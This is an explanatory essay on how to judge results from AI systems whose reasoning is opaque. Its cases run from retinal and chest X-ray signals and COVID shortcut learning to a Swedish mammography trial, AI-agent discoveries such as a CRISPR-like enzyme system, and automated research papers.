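An ophthalmologist can look at a photograph of your retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and see damage from diabetes or high blood pressure, but can't tell whether you are a man or a woman. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) described a Google neural network that could do so with few mistakes. Checking its answers is even easier than checking AlphaFold's, because a patient's sex is already on record. But nobody knew which features of the photographs the network depended on, so they couldn't predict when it would stop working.

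The team trained the network on photographs from 284,335 patients. Most came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a health study of volunteers aged 40 to 69. On 12,026 other Biobank volunteers and 999 other EyePACS patients, the network's AUC for sex was 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that if you pick a man and a woman at random, the network has a 97 per cent chance of giving the man the higher score for being male.

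The researchers also trained a network to predict who would have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. The network may have relied largely on the patient's age rather than discovering something about blood vessels. Age alone scored 0.66, and the photographs reveal it to within about 3.3 years on average. There were only 150 such events among the test patients, too few to show that the network had found anything beyond age.

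Google did not share its network for predicting sex from retinal photographs, so ophthalmologists could only speculate about which features it used. According to Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, the suggestions ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. They trained their own network on Biobank photographs, and it got 82.9 per cent right. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 86.5 per cent with software that lets doctors train a network without programming. Their network still got 77 per cent right on photographs that specialists had judged too poor to grade.

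All three teams used Biobank, though, so a quirk in how Biobank took its photographs could have misled all of them. The EyePACS test doesn't rule this out, because Google had trained on EyePACS photographs too. The best evidence is Korot and colleagues' test on 252 patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Accuracy was 85.4 per cent for eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision, but 69.4 per cent for eyes with a diseased fovea. So the signal is real but weaker in the kind of patient an eye hospital treats.

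### Race in a chest X-ray

Radiologists widely believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could. The researchers treated race as a social category and used patients' self-reported race. The networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from other hospital systems.

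The researchers then looked for a simple explanation. If the networks were really detecting body size, for example, body size alone should predict race about as well as the images do.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from recorded diagnoses alone | Up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these two alone | 0.61 |
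| Several of these at once | Combine age, sex, disease and body size | Up to 0.65 |
| Bone density | Hide the brightest parts of the X-ray and retrain | 0.94 to 0.96 |

They also degraded the images. When they removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, radiologists could not recognise the images as X-rays, but the networks still performed well. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did slightly better than guessing. Cutting out any one-ninth of the image made little difference, and the networks often did nearly as well with a single ninth as with the whole. Heavy blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but it would also ruin the images for diagnosis.

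These tests rule out several explanations individually, but they are weaker evidence against a combination of them, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge. A recorded diagnosis also contains much less information than an X-ray. It might say only that a patient has an enlarged heart, while the X-ray shows how large the heart is and what else is wrong. When the researchers trained a network on data with equal rates of disease in each group, the AUC fell to 0.75. Balancing the data may have left less to train on, but the drop is large enough that I suspect disease plays some part.

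Heart ultrasound gives another reason for caution. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos at different institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well across institutions. The networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

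The signal matters because a network could use it even if no one intended it to. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the X-ray work, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze all but the last layer of a network trained to detect disease, then retrained that layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. This shows that the disease network's internal numbers contained information about race, but not that its diagnoses depended on that information.

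If a diagnostic network used signs of a patient's race in an X-ray, a radiologist looking at the same image could not tell. A hospital that has recorded patients' race can still compare the network's error rates across racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues recommend these audits, partly because their experiments suggest that removing the signal from the images may be impossible.

### How an X-ray model learned the wrong thing

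Some hidden signals have nothing to do with the patient's body. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data for reasons unrelated to what the model is claimed to have found. For example, *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that predicted pneumonia by learning where an X-ray had been taken.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers announced accurate networks for detecting the disease in chest X-rays. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of models fit for clinical use. The paper names shortcuts as a major reason.

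DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt one of these networks to see what had gone wrong. Like the original developers, they took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a collection of 408 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and X-rays of other people from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, matched the diagnosis perfectly, so a network could score well by recognising where an image came from.

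The researchers first tested the network on X-rays from Spain, where it lost half of its predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. Counting a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not help either, so the drop was not just due to infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

Next they made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the small marker that labels the left or right side of the body. A second kind of network redrew healthy patients' X-rays to resemble the COVID-19 ones. It made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it often changed the markers and edges too.

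The most direct test was to change a suspicious feature and measure how the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 changed. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one. This raised the odds for the negative X-ray by a factor of about a million and lowered them for the positive one by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the odds for the negative X-ray by more than the marker had. In another test, moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners of the image raised the odds about 700-fold, although neither this change nor the marker swap affects whether a patient has COVID-19.

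Collecting the data more carefully helps, but it doesn't guarantee a dataset free of shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network on two Spanish collections from the same region, and it too did badly on outside data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one shortcut. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of those three was a Spanish collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. Its images may be consistent in sharpness and contrast, but combining them with images from elsewhere can introduce differences. A network that tests for sharpness also won't detect a marker.

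### Why a second hospital may not catch it

Developers often answer such worries by testing their network at another hospital. A sharp drop in accuracy is a useful warning, but a good result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shortcut may work at both hospitals.

Suppose two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. At each, 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia have a portable X-ray, and so do 20 per cent of the others. A network that only recognises portable X-rays will detect 80 per cent of pneumonia cases and rule out pneumonia in 80 per cent of the other patients. It will do equally well at both hospitals without having learned anything about lungs. On a ward where every patient is X-rayed in bed, it will classify them all as having pneumonia.

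DeGrave and colleagues found evidence of this problem. The COVID-19 patients were positioned differently from the others in both the mixed and the Spanish data, so a network could use position to identify them in either. Networks were also good at recognising a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If more men than women tested positive at both places, a network could score above chance just by recognising men. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their network's performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

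A better second test breaks the link between the suspected shortcut and the disease. In my example, developers could test the network only on portable X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues did something similar when they trained networks on images from a single machine and a single hospital, and the networks could still predict race. Testing at many hospitals also helps, especially if they work differently, but nobody can test for a shortcut they haven't thought of. AlphaFold's developers had a similar problem with proteins unlike those in its training data, but a crystallographer could at least measure a new protein's structure and check the prediction.

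### Turning the retinal signal into something visible

People can judge a signal better once they can see and measure it. Poplin and colleagues tried to locate theirs with maps of the retina, which mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller networks trained separately, which may have relied on different features. Even a reliable map would show only where the signal is. The disc's size, shape, colour or blood vessels could each be the clue.

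A Japanese group led by Yamashita measured features of the retina directly, including the angles between blood vessels and the colour around the disc. Together, these features gave an AUC of 0.78, well below the network's 0.97. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues object that Yamashita's group tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests, so a couple of its successes could be due to chance (the look-elsewhere effect).

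Dieck and colleagues covered small parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's score changed. The score usually changed most when they covered the area around the optic disc. After studying hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angle between certain vessels tended to differ between men and women, much as Yamashita's group had found.

They also tested a genetic explanation. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so should lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it evidently didn't need the pattern.

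To see whether people could use the vessel angles, Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online. It explained what to look for, gave players 50 practice photographs with feedback and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54 per cent. That was statistically better than guessing, but of no practical use. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else.

Delavari and colleagues had more success by separating the search for ideas from the tests of them:

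1. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They studied maps and other visualisations of the network and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, corrected for the number of tests, and confirmed five.

In men, the blood vessels were longer overall, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. The researchers taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance beforehand. Their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, which is very large compared with the differences between people, but this figure doesn't measure how often they were right.

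This is good evidence that the five differences exist, at least among patients at the Vancouver hospital that supplied the test photographs, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. To test that, somebody could edit the photographs, for example by lightening the area around the disc, and see whether the network's outputs change, as happened when DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes a 2024 system that produces edited medical images to show which visible features go with a prediction. The system can suggest hypotheses, but it can't establish why a feature and a condition go together.

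### A trial of 106,000 women

Doctors don't always need to know what a network has detected to find out whether it helps patients. They can use it for some patients and not others, and compare the results. When researchers assign patients at random, the two groups should have similar ages, illnesses and scanners, so these are unlikely to explain a large difference in outcomes.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report such a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers.

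The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. The group sizes in this table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
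| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers detected at screening was statistically significant and appeared across age groups and levels of breast density. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hard to see, screening detected 71.1 per cent of cancers with AI and 60 per cent without. False alarms were equally common in the two groups, at about 15 for every 1,000 women without cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, whose headline gets the interval result wrong, reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

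Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI acceptable if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, which they narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but not that it was better.

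The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. Based on the published percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the increase was in invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, and not in the earliest kind, which may never do so. The AI group also had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers, although the researchers did not test these differences statistically. Longer follow-up would show how many women benefited.

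### What the trial certifies, and when it lapses

The trial certifies a whole way of screening, including a particular version of the software, the rule for choosing one or two readers, the scanners, the Swedish radiologists and a programme that invites most women every 18 months to two years. It doesn't certify the software on its own or show that the software detects cancer for the right reasons. A shortcut that worked throughout the Swedish programme could have helped the software pass.

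If the developer updates the software, the trial will have tested only the old version. The developer could run the new version on stored mammograms from the trial, since doctors now know which of those women had cancer. This would catch a large loss of accuracy, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new version's advice. For instance, they might trust it too much and look less carefully at mammograms it rates as safe.

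A new scanner can change the sharpness and contrast of every image, so a hospital should compare the software's results on the old and new scanners before relying on the software. The standard practice that AI is compared with may also differ between countries. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so a trial comparing AI with two radiologists doesn't show how much AI would add there.

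A positive result can be less reliable in a different population even if the software is just as accurate. In the Swedish AI group, about 8 women in every 1,000 had cancer, and roughly 30 per cent of the women with a positive result had it. In a population with half as much cancer, this would fall to about 18 per cent, because the number of false alarms would stay nearly the same. The software can also work badly for one group of patients even if its average performance is good. The trial reported detection by age and breast density, but a hospital with a different mix of patients would need its own figures for the groups it treats.

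A hospital can update its AI system without repeating a trial of 106,000 women each time. A small change may need only a check on stored images, followed by close monitoring of missed cancers and false alarms. But somebody has to decide in advance which changes are small and be answerable if that judgement is wrong.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have also long accepted medicines without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show until 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, chemicals involved in pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have used lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century and still disagree about how it works.

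A convincing explanation cannot replace a trial, either. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these beats were more likely to die suddenly. In 1989 a randomised trial found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate.

The comparison with software has limits. An update can change a network's behaviour overnight, whereas an aspirin tablet always contains the same molecule. Knowing a drug's mechanism also helps doctors predict side effects and judge which new patients it might suit. Vane's discovery, for example, helped explain why aspirin irritates the stomach. Without such knowledge, doctors have to rely more heavily on testing each new use.

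### How the US regulator asks for evidence

In a January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way to tie the evidence for an AI model to a stated use. The draft covers models that companies use to support claims about the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* lists the proposal's seven steps.

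Suppose a company is testing a drug that can occasionally harm the heart. It wants to use a network that reads retinal photographs to decide which volunteers can go home without overnight monitoring. It would go through the steps like this:

1. Define the question: which volunteers can safely go home?
2. State the context of use, including who the volunteers are and whether doctors will consider anything besides the network's answer.
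3. Assess the risk. It is high if the network decides alone and a mistake could kill someone, and lower if a doctor also checks each volunteer's heart.
4. Plan how to show that the network is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and explain any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the network is adequate for this use.

If the final answer is no, the company could still give the network a smaller role, such as picking out volunteers who need extra monitoring. A network that is good enough for that might be far too unreliable to send people home. The company would also have to deal with updates and new kinds of patient under the draft's section on keeping a model credible for as long as it is used.

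IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated on 18 October, describes the guidance as still a nonbinding draft, and companies may use other approaches that satisfy the law. The guidance also wouldn't apply to software that helps radiologists read mammograms, because the FDA regulates that software separately as a medical device.

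## An enzyme system found by 950 AI agents

Doctors can test software that reads mammograms by counting how many of its thousands of answers are right, but a search for something new may produce only one answer. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents, working for 21 hours, had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The agents were copies of Claude, each given a job and left to carry it out. Within days a biologist in Copenhagen said that his team had already found the same system and had shared unpublished work on it with Claude.

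Biologists can check by computer whether the DNA contains the pattern the agents reported, but they need experiments to find out what it does. Biologists would need records of the search, which only Anthropic has, to learn whether the agents found the pattern without help.

### A pattern that resembles CRISPR

CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. It includes an array, a stretch of DNA in which the same short sequence repeats at regular intervals. The snippets between the repeats differ from one another, and many were copied from viruses that attacked the bacterium's ancestors. The cell copies the snippets into short pieces of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Each piece guides a protein to matching viral DNA, and the protein cuts it.

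Anthropic calls its system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the three parts of ART: the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array with 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat. ART resembles CRISPR systems in its layout, but it lacks the cas genes they carry nearby, including the gene for the cutting protein.

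Anthropic's scientists gave the agents a single instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partners and filed 19 reports for people to read. An agent found ART during a side investigation, when it was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeat "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the copies of the repeat and checked whether anyone had described a similar system.

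### From a pattern to a function

Although a search this large will turn up some candidates that look odd by chance, the repeats are almost certainly not accidental. If DNA letters were random, two given stretches of 20 letters would match about once in a trillion tries, and some ART arrays have more than a dozen copies. But repeated DNA is common, so the array might be unrelated to the enzyme next to it.

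Biologists can test this by finding the enzyme in distantly related viruses, counting how often the partner gene and the array are beside it, and then doing the same count for other genes. Close relatives shouldn't count separately, because they may all have inherited the arrangement from one ancestor. Anyone with the sequences can do this, so it hardly matters for this claim that nobody watched the search.

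Computers can't determine what the system does. In Anthropic's laboratory, human scientists found that the virus's array is copied into a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin adds that in published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, such RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That suggests the array does something, but the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the work appeared on a preprint server on 11 October, and five days later the function was still unknown.

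An obvious next experiment would be to purify the enzyme, mix it with the short RNAs and the building blocks of DNA, and see whether DNA forms. As a control, the scientists could alter the enzyme's active site, which should stop the reaction. To find out what ART does for the virus, they could delete it and see whether the virus still infects bacteria as well. They would need to test several conditions because if ART helps the virus compete with rival viruses, for example, deleting it would matter only when a rival is present.

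This could take a long time. Japanese researchers noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that bacteria use them against viruses until 2007, and gene editing came five years later. Many biologists therefore objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, mentions a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive, calling the finding "genuinely intriguing".

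### How much people guided the search

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes that this announcement limits the scientists' involvement to the initial prompt and the laboratory work, whereas the technical report describes a first phase that ran without human intervention and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

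The agents seem to have flagged the pattern on their own, and people then directed the analysis that led to a scientific paper. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to this account when he credited the discovery "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude.

People also influenced the first phase, because somebody decided to search for reverse transcriptases. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who says such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Finkelstein points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic says the same team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. None of this shows that anybody steered the agents towards ART. But the result would be less impressive if the team had tried twenty briefs and announced only the one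 that worked, and readers would need a complete record of the attempts to find out.

### The dispute with Copenhagen

The Copenhagen biologist is Mario Rodríguez Mestre. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it. Bot Mutiny adds that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, viruses with unusually large genomes, and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The researchers used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, but had not published their findings. Mestre said they had known about the repeats for more than a year.

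In September he told The New York Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. In October he told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same". He did not claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not prove it. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more earlier knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implied.

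Anthropic answered that it was not aware of any published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team could not access the transcripts. It did not respond to CNN's later request for comment.

These statements can all be true. Mestre's team had published nothing, so Anthropic could have searched the literature carefully and still missed the team's work. But Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", which makes it doubtful that Claude was the first to notice the pattern. The A-Lab's compounds were similarly new only in the sense that a database didn't include them, and OpenAI also presented its Yang–Mills proof without properly crediting earlier work.

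Outsiders can't yet check either side's account, because the evidence about training is inside Anthropic and the evidence of what Mestre knew is in unpublished drafts. Some of those drafts were on his private Claude account. If he agreed, an independent person could compare the dated files with the agents' report.

Another useful test would be to repeat the search by giving the same brief and database to a model whose training ended before Mestre's team began using Claude, or to one from a company whose models the team never used. If several such models flagged ART, the result could be explained without a leak, though a leak would still be possible. If only recent Claude models flagged it, it would be more plausible that they had learned about ART in training, though they might just be better at the task.

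Biologists have more reason to think the pattern is real and worth studying if Mestre's team and the agents found it independently, but the second finding adds much less support if information passed from one to the other.

### Google's AI co-scientist and an unpublished answer

Google used a similar coincidence in February 2025 as evidence that its AI co-scientist worked. The co-scientist is a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested it on a question whose answer they had found but not yet published.

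They study genetic elements that live in bacterial chromosomes. The elements make their own protein shells but need tails from viruses to spread to new cells. Each type of tail fits only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that nearly identical elements appeared in quite different species. The group's experiments showed that the shells can leave a cell without tails and then pick up tails from different viruses, which let them enter different species.

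When the researchers asked the co-scientist how the elements spread so widely, it returned five hypotheses within two days. It ranked first the hypothesis that the elements use tails from a wide range of viruses. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

This was a blind test, like the CASP contest for protein structures. A match is unlikely to be luck if there are many plausible answers. With 20 equally likely answers, a random first choice would be right 5 per cent of the time, and a random list of five would include the right answer 25 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore need to decide beforehand whether a match further down the list counts, and how exact a match has to be.

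But the co-scientist had a large hint. New Scientist pointed out that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group, which reported that the elements steal virus tails to spread. The researchers then thought the elements took tails only from viruses in the same cell, and the system had to drop that restriction to reach the new answer. Penadés agreed that all the pieces were already in print and said the system had put them together.

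If the hint reduced the plausible answers from 20 to four, a lucky first choice would become five times as likely. The match is still evidence that the system can combine published clues, which is useful because the specialists had not made the connection at first. It is weaker evidence that the system can have an idea nobody has hinted at. A fairer test would give the same papers to biologists outside the group and see how many reach the answer. It would also cover many unpublished results and report the failures, which companies have little reason to publicise. Biologists should believe the mechanism because of the London experiments, which would be just as convincing if the co-scientist had guessed wrong.

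### Checking a sample of Kosmos's statements

Other developers have tried to measure how often their systems are right. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name made by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad goal. Its agents spend up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses, and then Kosmos writes three or four reports. An average run produces 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers. At 15 minutes a paper, reading them would take a person more than two months of full-time work.

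Every statement in a Kosmos report cites either a paper or a code file, so a reader can trace its source. To check whether the statements were also correct, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 of them from three reports they considered representative. They asked expert scientists to mark each one "supported" or "refuted" by doing their own analysis or searching the literature. The experts could not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited, which made the audit stricter because they could not simply follow Kosmos's reasoning and accept it.

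Mitchener and colleagues give the results as percentages, and only one set of counts fits them:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The low score for interpretation matters most, because a discovery is usually an interpretation. In one run, Kosmos studied why cooling protects the brains of mice. It found higher levels of certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and concluded that the brain was recycling old material instead of making more from scratch. But the data gave only the amounts present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making or recycling nucleotides. Mitchener and colleagues accept that these data could not settle the point.

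With only 19 statements of this type, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 36 to 77 per cent. The statements also came from just three reports, so one unusually good or bad report could shift the result. The experts could not answer "can't tell". Some disagreements may also have been the expert's mistake, as happened with the physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved.

Kosmos also reproduced three findings that it had not looked up during its runs. In the mouse study, its estimates for the 15 most important substances were almost identical to the original researchers'. But both used the same measurements, so the agreement mostly shows that Kosmos calculated correctly and doesn't confirm the finding as a second experiment would. Another of the three had already been published, and Kosmos's language models could have learned it in training even though no agent opened the paper.

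Known results can therefore leak into a test through the training data, the documents a system receives, the wording of the question, or a search during the run. People who know the answer can also leak it after the run by picking the output that comes closest to it.

### Long chains of statements

A scientific argument often depends on many statements at once, so even with an accuracy of 79.4 per cent per statement, it can be likely to contain an error. If the errors are independent, the chance that every statement is right is about 32 per cent for five statements and about 10 per cent (0.794¹⁰) for ten.

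Errors in the statements are probably not independent, though. If an agent mislabels two groups of mice early on, many later statements will be wrong for the same reason, while a report without such a mistake may be nearly all correct. Suppose half the reports are 95 per cent accurate and the other half 63.8 per cent, which gives the same average. Ten statements will all be right about 60 per cent of the time in a good report and 1 per cent of the time in a bad one, or about 30 per cent overall, which is three times the first estimate.

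A conclusion can also still be supported when one of the statements is false, if it doesn't depend on that statement or if other evidence is enough without it. An auditor therefore needs to know how the statements support each other as well as how many are true.

A random sample is good for estimating the overall error rate. If 5 per cent of the statements in a very long report were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about one time in 20, so a clean sample would be fairly strong evidence that the rate was lower. But a sample of 60 will miss a single fatal mistake among 1,000 statements 94 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to check every statement that the main conclusion depends on and to sample the rest.

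### What a provenance record should contain

To do this for ART, an auditor would need a provenance record, which shows where a result came from. A usable one would include:

- the exact brief, who wrote it, and any earlier briefs and runs that the team abandoned
- the version of the model, the date its training data ended and what kinds of private data the developer excluded
- the version of each database, every query and the number of records it returned
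- the code, the papers the agents opened, and the scores of all 3,564 candidate families, including the rejected ones
- every human message or decision, with a name and a time, in a separate file short enough to read
- the laboratory notebooks, including failed experiments

The database queries matter because agents can get them wrong. In an article on AI agents in biology, Anthropic describes a test in which several agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the researchers added an ordinary program that handles the same request the same way every time. Without a log of the queries, a biologist could not tell whether a gene was missing from the viruses or only from the agents' download.

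The team should also publish a digital fingerprint of the record as soon as the run ends. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, and it changes if anybody edits them. The company could then keep the record private for a while and later prove that it had not altered the files. Researchers like Mestre could also publish fingerprints of their unpublished drafts to show that a finding existed on a certain date without revealing it.

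Even a complete record can't show whether something in the model's training made an agent more likely to notice a repeat, because the effects of training are spread across the weights. The record can establish that the agent wrote about a repeat it could see "by eye" and that no person had mentioned one. It also won't include any corridor conversation that led somebody to choose reverse transcriptases.

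The record would also be far too long to read. Constantin reports that the search used 215.6 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If they were all ordinary English, one person would need about five years to read them full-time. People can search the record for particular names or genes, but they will find only what they think to look for. They could ask another AI system to read all of it, but would then have to decide how far to trust its summary.

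## Research papers written by software

People wrote the paper on ART, although agents had done much of the search. Other systems now choose a question, run the experiments and write the manuscript in a journal's format. Referees may not know that software wrote it.

*Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication has always certified both that a result holds and that a qualified person contributed enough to claim it. Referees had no reason to separate the two while people wrote every paper. They also rely on that person's involvement when they judge the result. A referee who reads about an experiment usually assumes that somebody looked at the data, remembers the failed attempts and would be embarrassed if a colleague found one that had been hidden. With an automated paper, there may be no such person.

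### The AI Scientist

In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three short papers by its system, the AI Scientist, for double-blind peer review at a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference. The system had generated the ideas, run the experiments and written the papers. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed to do beforehand (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

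This was a fairer test than many, because Sakana reported the rejections too. But one success in three attempts is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. Readers would also need to know how many papers the system had produced and how these three were chosen. Workshops generally accept more preliminary work than the main conference.

Another company, Intology, reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted to the main programme of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the referees. *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of social media posts, mentions that Nature has since published a paper about the AI Scientist. That paper is evidence of what the system's developers built, but it doesn't make the system's own findings more reliable.

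Conference review is also partly random. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. For example, if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers but only 12 or 13 of those are the same, they disagree on about 25 papers, and each rejects about half of the papers the other accepts.

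Software makes it cheap to produce many papers, which raises the chance that at least one is accepted by luck. If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, which it can announce without mentioning the rejections.

### Grading by people who had worked on the question

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, and gave the central question of each paper to an AI agent. The researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

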